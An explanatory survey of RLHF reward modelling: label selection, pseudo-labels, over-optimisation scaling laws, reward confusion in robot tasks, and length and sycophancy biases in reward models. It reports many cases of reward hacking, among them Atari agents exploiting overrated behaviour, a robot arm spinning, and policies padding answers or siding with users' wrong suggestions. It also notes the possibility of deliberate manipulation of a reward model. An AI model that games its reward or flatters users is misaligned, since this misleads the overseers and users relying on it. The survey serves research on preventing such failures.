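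The same AI expert both taught the reward model and measured the final result, as in the Google DeepMind experiment. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The savings are also measured in graded outputs rather than time spent, and a detailed critique would take a person far longer than it takes an AI expert.

### Why studies of query selection disagree

In the 2017 experiments, choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing by the expected value of the answer instead. The tests used simulated comparisons, so the worse performance cannot be due to people being confused by difficult clips.

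Ye and Benton also found no benefit from choosing outputs on which the small model's repeated grades varied most, or outputs on which the small model and the expert disagreed most. Neither choice produced better grading instructions than a random sample. Two sets of instructions written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods did on average.

In that test, the program selected only the five to ten examples that went into the grading instructions, from a pool of about 100. Checking the instructions took another 800 to 960 expert grades, so even a perfect choice of examples could barely have reduced the total number of grades. Choosing by disagreement with the expert also required the expert to grade the whole pool first. Ye and Benton did not test selection for the larger sets of critiques used to train the reward model, where it might have saved more grading.

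The difference between the 2017 and 2026 results probably has several causes, one of which is the quality of the ensemble. A variance calculated from three predictions is very unreliable. If the predictions followed a normal distribution, the estimate's typical error would be as large as the variance itself, compared with about 14% of the variance for 100 predictions. With only three predictions, a program that picks the pair with the highest variance from many pairs will often pick one whose variance is high by chance.

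The effect of selecting questions also depends on the pool they are drawn from. The 2017 program could choose pairs from anywhere in the recent play. If the reward models disagreed most about rare situations, many of the questions would be about those, and the reward model would be trained on fewer of the ordinary situations it mostly had to score. The Google DeepMind program chose between responses to the same prompt. Each prompt still received one question, so selection could not crowd out a whole topic.

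The studies also defined success differently. Under Zhao and Jun's strict standard, it makes sense to collect many labels on near-ties, but the same number of labels on other pairs may improve a policy more. A rule for choosing which pairs to label can make a reward model more accurate on a fixed set of pairs without improving the policy.

These explanations are partly conjecture, because the experiments differed in all these ways at once. For a developer, the evidence favours using a large ensemble to choose between responses to the same prompt, after first comparing this method with random choice on a small budget. The comparison should measure labelling time as well as the number of labels, because a selected pair is often harder to judge than a random one, and a person may take longer and make more mistakes. A simulated judge takes no longer over a hard pair, so the savings measured with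 one don't account for this extra time.

### Letting a model label the rest

Most behaviour stays unlabelled, however well the program chooses its questions. A pseudo-label is a label that a program assigns to such behaviour, usually with a model trained on the human labels. Training on pseudo-labels is one form of the semi-supervised learning that Christiano described in 2016.

An early robotics study, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016), shows why unlabelled experience can help. It considers a robot that receives rewards in a few settings, such as a laboratory with measuring equipment, but has to work in many others. Training a reward model in the laboratory and using it everywhere often worked better than transferring the laboratory policy unchanged, but the reward model could fail in settings that looked different.

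One method first trains a policy in settings where rewards are available and records it doing the task. A second policy then practises in new settings without rewards. A reward model learns to score the recorded runs above the second policy's attempts, and the second policy trains to raise its score. As the attempts improve, the reward model has to find finer differences between them and the recordings, so the unlabelled attempts help to shape the reward. In simulated control tasks, this method generalised better than both the first policy and a reward model trained only on the settings with rewards.

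Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, worked with recordings of a simulated robot arm that moved objects in a basket. Each of four tasks had around 8,000 episodes, of which between 181 and 371 were labelled as successful. The labels didn't mark when in the episode the robot succeeded.

The program began with rough guesses. In the labelled episodes, it gave every moment before a certain time a reward of 0 and every later moment a reward of 1. It gave every moment in the unlabelled episodes a reward of 0. Many of these zeros were wrong, because only about one in 16 successful episodes had a label.

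To correct the false zeros, the program split the episodes into halves, trained a separate reward model on each, and used each model to score the other half. Suppose an unlabelled episode in the second half ends with a banana correctly stacked. The model trained on the first half never trained on that episode's false zero, so it may give the ending 0.7 based on its resemblance to labelled successes. This score becomes the new target for the model trained on the second half. The program repeated the exchange several times.

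Agents that only imitated the labelled episodes scored between a third and two thirds as much as agents trained on the true rewards. Agents trained on the refined pseudo-labels came close to the true-reward agents in several tasks. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that the policy could do well with an imperfect reward model. The training method limited the effect of the reward model's errors by weighting only actions that already appeared in the recordings.

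In 2026, Galatolo and Beloucif reported a more modest result for language models. They used activation probes to turn 500 human labels into 50,000 pseudo-labels, which were about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 human labels for most of the models they tested.

Even random mistakes make pseudo-labels less informative. When a fraction $q$ of the labels is correct, each one carries roughly $(2q-1)^2$ as much information as a perfect label. At 80% accuracy this is 0.36, so 10,000 pseudo-labels would be worth about 3,600 perfect ones. At 60% they would be worth about 400.

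A reward model's labelling mistakes are rarely random. If the first model overrates long answers, its pseudo-labels will favour long answers throughout the unlabelled data, and a second model trained on them will learn the same preference with more confidence. Splitting the data prevents a model from memorising its own pseudo-labels, but it cannot correct a bias that both halves share. New human labels can help correct that bias, particularly where they differ from the pseudo-labels.

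### A few careful judgements or many quick ones

The same arithmetic gives a first answer to how people should spend a fixed number of hours. Suppose a quick judgement takes four seconds and is right 75% of the time, while a careful one takes two minutes and is right 95% of the time. In an hour, a person can make 900 quick judgements, which are as informative as 225 perfect labels, or 30 careful ones, which are as informative as about 24. Quick judgements are the better use of time unless their accuracy falls below about 58%.

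Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier studies that ranked whole performances, but used less than ten times as much human time. They also solved much harder tasks, partly because they had better learning algorithms.

The robot-arm study found a similar trade-off between coarse and detailed labels. Agents trained on episodes marked only as successful did as well as agents whose labels gave the reward at every moment, when they had 6 to 12 times as many labelled episodes, depending on the task. The simulator supplied both kinds of label, so the study does not show which would have taken a person longer.

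The calculation fails when quick judgements share the same mistake. This happened when judges rewarded copied sentences in the 2019 summaries, and perhaps also with the confusing clips of Qbert. More labels reduce random error but not shared mistakes, which only a closer look at the behaviour can reduce.

Ye and Benton's tasks need careful reading, because nobody can judge a research plan in four seconds. Their result supports asking for a critique once an expert has read the work. It does not show that critiques beat a larger number of scores for the same money, since both reward models were trained on the same number of stories. If a person needs five minutes to read and score a story and ten more to write a critique, one critique costs as much as three scores, and the experiment did not test whether three times as many scores would have closed the gap.

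The totals would be large in either case. A twentieth of 150,000 stories is still 7,500, and critiquing them at 15 minutes each would take 1,875 hours, nearly a year of full-time work for one expert.

A developer can estimate the right balance between quick and careful judgements before spending most of the budget. Ordinary judges would quickly judge a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, and experts would then judge the same pairs carefully. Comparing the results would show how often the quick answers are wrong and whether the mistakes tend to favour one kind of answer, such as longer or more confident ones. If the mistakes look random, most of the money should go to quick judgements. If they look systematic, the experts' time is better spent on the kinds of pair that the quick judges get wrong.

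## What happens when training moves the system away from the behaviour people judged?

A reward model learns from behaviour that people have judged, but training the policy then changes its behaviour. The policy does more of whatever scores well, including anything that scores well by mistake. The difference between the judged behaviour and the new behaviour is called distribution shift. If training continues after higher scores stop meaning better behaviour, the result is over-optimisation.

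### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a certain trick, such as claiming to have checked a fact, and the reward model wrongly gives those responses the top score but ranks all others perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain the trick, so the reward model is right about 99.8% of the time. A developer who tests it on 400 random comparisons has a 45% chance of seeing no mistakes.

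Now the developer uses best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. It picks a response that uses the trick whenever there is one among the $n$, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$. Suppose that the true quality of ordinary responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a response using the trick has a true quality of −3.

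| Responses to choose from | Chance of picking the trick | Average quality of the best ordinary response | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | About 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | −0.71 |

The reward model's score for the selected response rises with each row. True quality also rises at first, because the search finds better ordinary responses, but then collapses. The rows all use the same reward model and differ only in the amount of searching.

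Reinforcement learning can reach the same result without drawing 1,000 samples per prompt. Each time a trick that the reward model overrates gets a high score, training makes it a little more likely, so it appears and is rewarded more often. Underrating a good response does less damage, because the policy avoids it and loses only one option among many.

### What happened when the labels stopped

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. The Atari agents still had 5,500 comparisons, all simulated. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any. Its volleys were extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events.

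An untrained Pong agent loses almost every point, so its clips show hardly any won points. This is probably why the reward model learned only half of the goal, which was to avoid losing points. It correctly scored an endless volley above losing, but its scores gave the agent no reason to try anything better. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to give feedback throughout training.

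Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test the following year. For each of nine games, they took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This reward model had learned from comparisons from a whole run, including the skilled play at the end, so it should have made the task easier.

The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score plummeted, because they had found behaviour that the reward model overrated.

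The old comparisons covered what the first agent did in the game. When that agent found a loophole, new comparisons could correct the reward model as soon as the behaviour became common. A new agent behaves differently and can encounter errors that nobody had a reason to correct. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped. Even with continuing feedback, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Ye and Benton later saw a similar decline in a language model's agreement with an expert as the policy trained.

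### The over-optimisation laws

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they have to judge the policy again at every stage of training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

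The policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters. It trained on the proxy's scores, and the researchers tracked the gold model's scores as the true standard. They measured how far the policy had moved by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})},$$

the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the original. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000.

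The gold score, measured from the original policy's average, followed a simple curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

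Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start of training, where it gives an infinite slope.

The distance $d$ does not measure optimisation equally well for both methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

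Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clear rule for how the constants depend on the number of labels. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that error through larger size or more labels.

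A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a smaller one, since it started from a higher level. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This comparison covers only two sizes.

### Why the true score falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true scores and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score 4 points above the mean will then, on average, have a true score 2 points above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but higher proxy scores still go with higher quality. With noise of this kind, training improves the policy less than the proxy scores indicate, but never makes it worse.

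The true score falls only if the relation between the reward model's score and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the judges saw, and the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen trained policies in other experiments write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

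The gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so these experiments cannot show what happens when the labels misstate what people want. The gold and proxy models may also share errors because they are the same kind of model. Gao and colleagues also warned that the laws may fail for a policy that can deliberately manipulate its reward model, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do.

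### What later work confirmed and revised

Direct preference optimisation and related methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

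In 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing rule for labels, which is that the best achievable quality with $M$ comparisons follows the curve $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$. Their theory also explains the finding by Gao and colleagues that the true score at first rises in proportion to $d$.

The rule held for best-of-n sampling and for an idealised form of KL-penalised training that gave extra weight to high-scoring responses among 8,192 samples. It also roughly held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. But it describes only the height of the peak, not how fast quality falls beyond it.

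### Low error on the labels does not ensure a good policy

The example of the trick is one case of a general result. Let $L$ be the reward model's average squared error on the labelled behaviour. Let $w$ be the number of times more often the policy produces a given behaviour than it occurs in the labelled data, and let $C$ be the average of $w^2$ over the labelled data. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

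$$|\text{predicted average reward} - \text{true average reward}| \le \sqrt{C \times L}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a bound with the same two components and calls the coefficient for the policy's movement an amplification factor.

Suppose the reward model overrates the trick by 1 point and makes no other mistakes. The trick makes up 0.1% of the labelled behaviour, so $L = 0.001$. Before training, $C = 1$ and the predicted average can be off by at most 0.03. If the policy comes to use the trick every time, $w$ is 1,000 for the trick and 0 for everything else, so $C = 1{,}000$. The limit is now 1 point, which is also the actual error. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for this policy, $L$ would have to be 100 times smaller.

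The bound requires every behaviour the policy can produce to have some chance of appearing in the labelled data. Otherwise, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Training can also produce a poor policy when the reward model predicts that policy's reward accurately, because the model may underestimate a better one. If training finds the policy with the highest predicted reward, its true reward can fall short of the best possible by up to the amount the model overestimates that policy's reward plus the amount it underestimates the best policy's. The labels therefore have to cover both policies. In Pong, the early labels covered the endless volley well enough but not the scoring that the agent should have learned.

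*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, studies this gap between low error on the training distribution and a good policy. In terms of the bound, the danger arises when the labelled data contain so little of some bad behaviour that misjudging it barely raises $L$, and the policy is free to move towards that behaviour. The danger disappears if $L$ is small enough for how far the policy can move. But the developer has to know that distance, and the reward model's accuracy does not measure it.

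### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too weak a signal. Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad answer. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second gives a signal only a fiftieth as strong. Multiplying every score by 50 would fix this case, but it would not help much if the scores were close together only for the policy's usual answers and already far apart for answers it almost never writes.

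Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores are spread across the policy's own responses to a prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles the minimum time. In a simplified setting, they also showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast.

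They then trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed in the share of prompts whose labelled responses came from the policy itself, before reinforcement learning, rather than from a public data set. A larger reward model supplied all the labels and served as the true standard.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public responses | Reward variance |
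|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |

In the bottom row, the reward model with the best accuracy on the public responses was the worst on the responses it would have to score in training, so a test on other people's data can be misleading. Razin and colleagues report that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Using the policy's own responses for half of the prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy on the public responses.

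The researchers also built a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. Policies trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

Accuracy still matters for longer training. Policies trained on the learned reward models stopped improving in true quality sooner, and some could get worse. In another test, the public reward model with the widest spread of scores produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Best-of-n sampling differs because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

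### Fresh labels, and new uses for old ones

The case for fresh labels rests mainly on the Atari experiments, where loopholes lasted only when the feedback had stopped. Fresh labels help because the more often the policy exploits an error, the more often the judges see it. At the start, a batch of 64 random pairs has only about a 12% chance of containing the trick. Once the policy uses it in a fifth of its responses, about 23 of the 64 pairs contain it, and the judges can mark it down. An error that the policy exploits only occasionally may never receive enough labels, and fresh labels from the same judges will repeat any bias in the old ones.

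Gao and colleagues used their law to calculate how much fresh labels might help. If developers train a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, and the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ in each, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta d \ln k$$

compared with a single round of length $d$. With four rounds, the policy could go four times as far before reaching its peak, for four times the gain. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up, and the researchers did not test either assumption. The formula must also fail at some point, because it promises unlimited gains from more and more rounds.

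Aouad and colleagues give a much less hopeful figure for labels collected in advance. In their theory, four times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by only about 1.4. The two results don't contradict each other, because this theory assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose the next pairs, whereas collecting fresh labels from a changing policy does use them. It isn't known how much of the difference would remain with human judges.

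Which responses get the new labels also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a developer who corrects a cheap automatic judge with a limited number of true labels. It proves a bound on the policy's shortfall that depends on the judge's remaining error and on how well the labelled responses cover a range of policies, from the one the corrected judge would produce to the one the true reward would produce. If rewards are bounded, the error is too, but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large.

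Nobody knows the true reward in advance, so the paper's method collects labels covering the policies that each of a set of plausible rewards would produce. Labelling only the current policy's responses could miss good behaviour that the policy has not yet learned, as the early Pong labels did.

A cheaper remedy is to reuse old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on them at intervals, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the policy has become more likely to write. A pair that is now five times as likely counts five times as much. The paper reports significant improvements over standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

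To calculate the weights, developers need to know how likely the original policy was to write each response, which they may not know for comparisons collected elsewhere. Reweighting also cannot add information that the old data lack, so it will not reveal the trick if no old pair contains it.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, but it isn't much larger for a rare behaviour than for a common one. If the original policy used a trick once in 1,000 responses and the trained policy uses it every time, the divergence is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ (this $\beta$ is not the constant in the laws), the penalty is 0.35. For a trick that the original policy used once in a million responses, the penalty would be 0.69, only twice as much.

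A stronger penalty can suppress the trick. Suppose the trick scores 1 point more than every other response, and the others all score the same. The policy that best balances score against penalty uses the trick almost always when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.05, 96% of the time at 0.1, and 13% of the time at 0.2. But the penalty also holds back good behaviour that was rare in the original policy.

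Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between the apparent and the true gain. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

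The researchers used PPO, which also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

### Ensembles and cautious scores

Several reward models are unlikely to make the same random mistake. Suppose three of them score an unfamiliar response 6, 0 and 0, and a familiar one 1.1, 1 and 0.9. The unfamiliar response has the higher average, 2 to 1, but a more cautious rule that takes the lowest score ranks the familiar one higher, 0.9 to 0. Under that rule, the policy can get a high reward for a bad response only if all three models overrate it. If each model overrates one bad response in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only one in 1,000.

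Reward models in an ensemble often make related mistakes because they usually learn from the same comparisons. The agents in the 2017 system trained on the average of three reward models. The test with early labels kept this ensemble and changed only when the comparisons were made, and the agents still played endless volleys. All three models lacked examples of scoring, and using the lowest of their reward estimates could not have supplied them.

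The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical way to account for the reward model's uncertainty. Aouad and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles and cautious scoring reduce the harm. In one of the studies they cite, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Razin and colleagues point out that combining several reward models may also help by making it less likely that the policy's usual responses will all get nearly the same score.

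In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the ideally cautious score for a response is the average of all the true values it might have, given the labels and correct assumptions about how quality varies. A response that nobody judged gets the population average instead of a confident guess. If a policy relies only on the labels and the prompt, its expected score under this rule equals its expected true quality, so raising the expected score cannot lower the quality on average.

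Real reward models do not meet this standard. They extend patterns from the labelled responses to unfamiliar ones, and nobody can write down the correct assumptions for human language. In theory, coming closer to the standard still helps. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cautious policy can succeed where one based directly on the best-fitting scores fails, provided that the labels cover good behaviour. However, caution also discourages new behaviour that people would have liked.

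### Deciding when to stop

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place but ends training before they outweigh the gains. Under the reinforcement learning law, stopping somewhat late seems to do fairly little harm, since the policy still keeps 61% of its best gain at twice the distance of the peak. Without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a policy that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose the whole gain after about 2,700.

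The reward model's own score cannot show where the peak is. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the run seems to be going well because the training reward keeps rising, while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The signs it lists include wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. Many developers train for only a few passes through the prompts, which limits the decline but may stop training well before the peak.

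To find the peak, people have to compare the policy's current responses with those of the original policy at several points in training. With 400 comparisons at each point, the measured win rate has a 95% chance of being within about 5 percentage points of the true one. Ten checks take 4,000 comparisons, nearly three quarters of the number that trained an Atari agent. Choosing the version with the highest measured win rate also creates a mild form of the same problem, because its score is partly due to luck. The developer therefore needs a new set of comparisons to measure how good that version is.

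## What if the labels fit more than one rule?

Two rules can rank every pair of answers that people compared the same way, yet rank other answers differently. If the better answer in every labelled pair was also the longer one, a reward model could learn to score quality, length or any mixture of the two, and each would fit the labels equally well.

To see why, let a reward model give $q$ points to the better answer in a pair for its quality and $l$ points to the longer answer for its length. In the labelled pairs one answer gets both, so the gap in score is $q + l$. If judges pick the better answer 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when

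$$q + l = \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2.$$

The labels determine only this sum. A reward model with $q = 2.2$ and $l = 0$ has the same loss, and the same accuracy on held-out comparisons of this kind, as one with $q = 0$ and $l = 2.2$. But when a short right answer competes with a long wrong one, the gap is $q - l$, so the first model gives the right answer a 90% chance of being preferred and the second gives it 10%. By contrast, the constant that comparisons leave undetermined was harmless because it doesn't change the order of the responses.

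Only pairs in which the better answer is shorter can determine $q - l$, so adding more of the usual pairs doesn't help. A hundred of these shorter-is-better pairs would usually be enough to estimate it to within about 0.65, which is enough to distinguish 2.2 from −2.2. If one pair in 1,000 is of this kind, a data set of 5,500 comparisons contains five or six, and a test on a few hundred held-out comparisons will probably contain none.

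*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. It cites a similar mistake in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

### A robot arm that learned to spin

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In the other two tasks discussed below, a robot spoon-feeds a person or scratches an itch on a person's arm. A program that knew the true reward labelled up to 52,326 comparisons for each task, so the labels in the main experiment contained no mistakes.

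| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward for Reacher averaged 45.0 for the failed policy and only 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning therefore did not cause the failure, since it found a policy that the reward model scored highly.

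The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the labelled runs, faster rotation was correlated with slightly better performance, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight barely affected the ranking of ordinary runs, but the policy spun the arm faster than in any labelled run. At those speeds, even a small weight produced a large reward.

In most of the labelled runs of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. If a spoon moves from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to 10 centimetres behind it, the distance falls from 10 to 0 and rises back to 10, but the signed difference keeps falling, from 10 to 0 to −10. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

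More labels of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. On another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, the reward model clearly ranked the wrong policy higher only when trained on the smallest data set. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

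Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on Reacher. For itch scratching, neither that nor a larger reward model was enough. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched. A developer can add such an input only after working out what the reward model is missing.

Tien and colleagues also tried fresh labels. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old runs, and retrained both models. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed badly. They describe the test as preliminary, but it suggests that fresh labels may not always work as well as they did in Atari.

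### Length and other surface features

A spurious feature is one that correlates with quality in the labels without being part of it. Length is the best-studied example in language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured its effect while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they generated a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model with no length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded.

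All five reward models tested showed a length bias, but in different directions. When answers were of similar length, the oldest model was no better than chance at telling correct from wrong, but it usually ranked padded correct answers above wrong ones. Several newer models penalised padding instead, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

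Length does not dominate every reward model's scores. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five responses each and found that the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest of the five was chosen for 31% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length could account for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

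Formatting can matter too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs among the features that can bias a reward model. Fein and colleagues found that starting a correct answer with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

They also tested whether the five reward models favoured answers that agreed with the user. They used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases.

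To reduce the length bias, the researchers subtracted the reward model's average activations on short correct answers from its average on long ones. The difference is a direction that roughly represents length, and they removed the activations' component along it before the model computed its score. On new prompts, the correlation between length and score in the oldest model fell from 0.61 to 0.07, and average accuracy across the five models barely changed. The same approach failed for agreement with the user. It could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

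### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A developer who finds a length bias might subtract points for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training a 3-billion-parameter policy with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. As the penalty rose, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. But the policy also became more confident, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

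Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so ordinary training on the reward model's scores had not caused the damage. Hedging makes an answer longer, so at 8 points per 100 tokens, a 20-token caveat lowers its score by 1.6 points. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment covered one policy and one reward model, with four runs at each setting.

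Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on fixed test data can certify that a correction has worked. They constructed cases that differed only in the policy's starting behaviour, with the same reward model, correction and test data. Every test score was identical, even if the tester knew the true reward, but the outcomes after training ranged from a clean improvement to a worse policy.

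The researchers therefore recommend measuring what the trained policy writes, and tracking confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) as well as length. Even a thorough check covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward models and found that none reported enough of these measurements.

### What reward-model benchmarks can detect

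Public benchmarks test how a reward model handles cases outside its own training set. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, where they chose between two responses. Part of that drop comes from the larger number of responses. If a model has a 95% chance of ranking the good response above each bad one, and those chances are independent, it ranks the good response above all three only 86% of the time.

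The best model tested averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% at following instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. Questions in one group, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer and give the correct colours similar scores. A large gap between the scores for "red" and "green" would mean the model had learned an arbitrary rule.

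That top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is also one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and it favoured users' wrong suggestions 31% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues used the same model in their length-penalty experiment. A leading benchmark score evidently does not rule out either problem.

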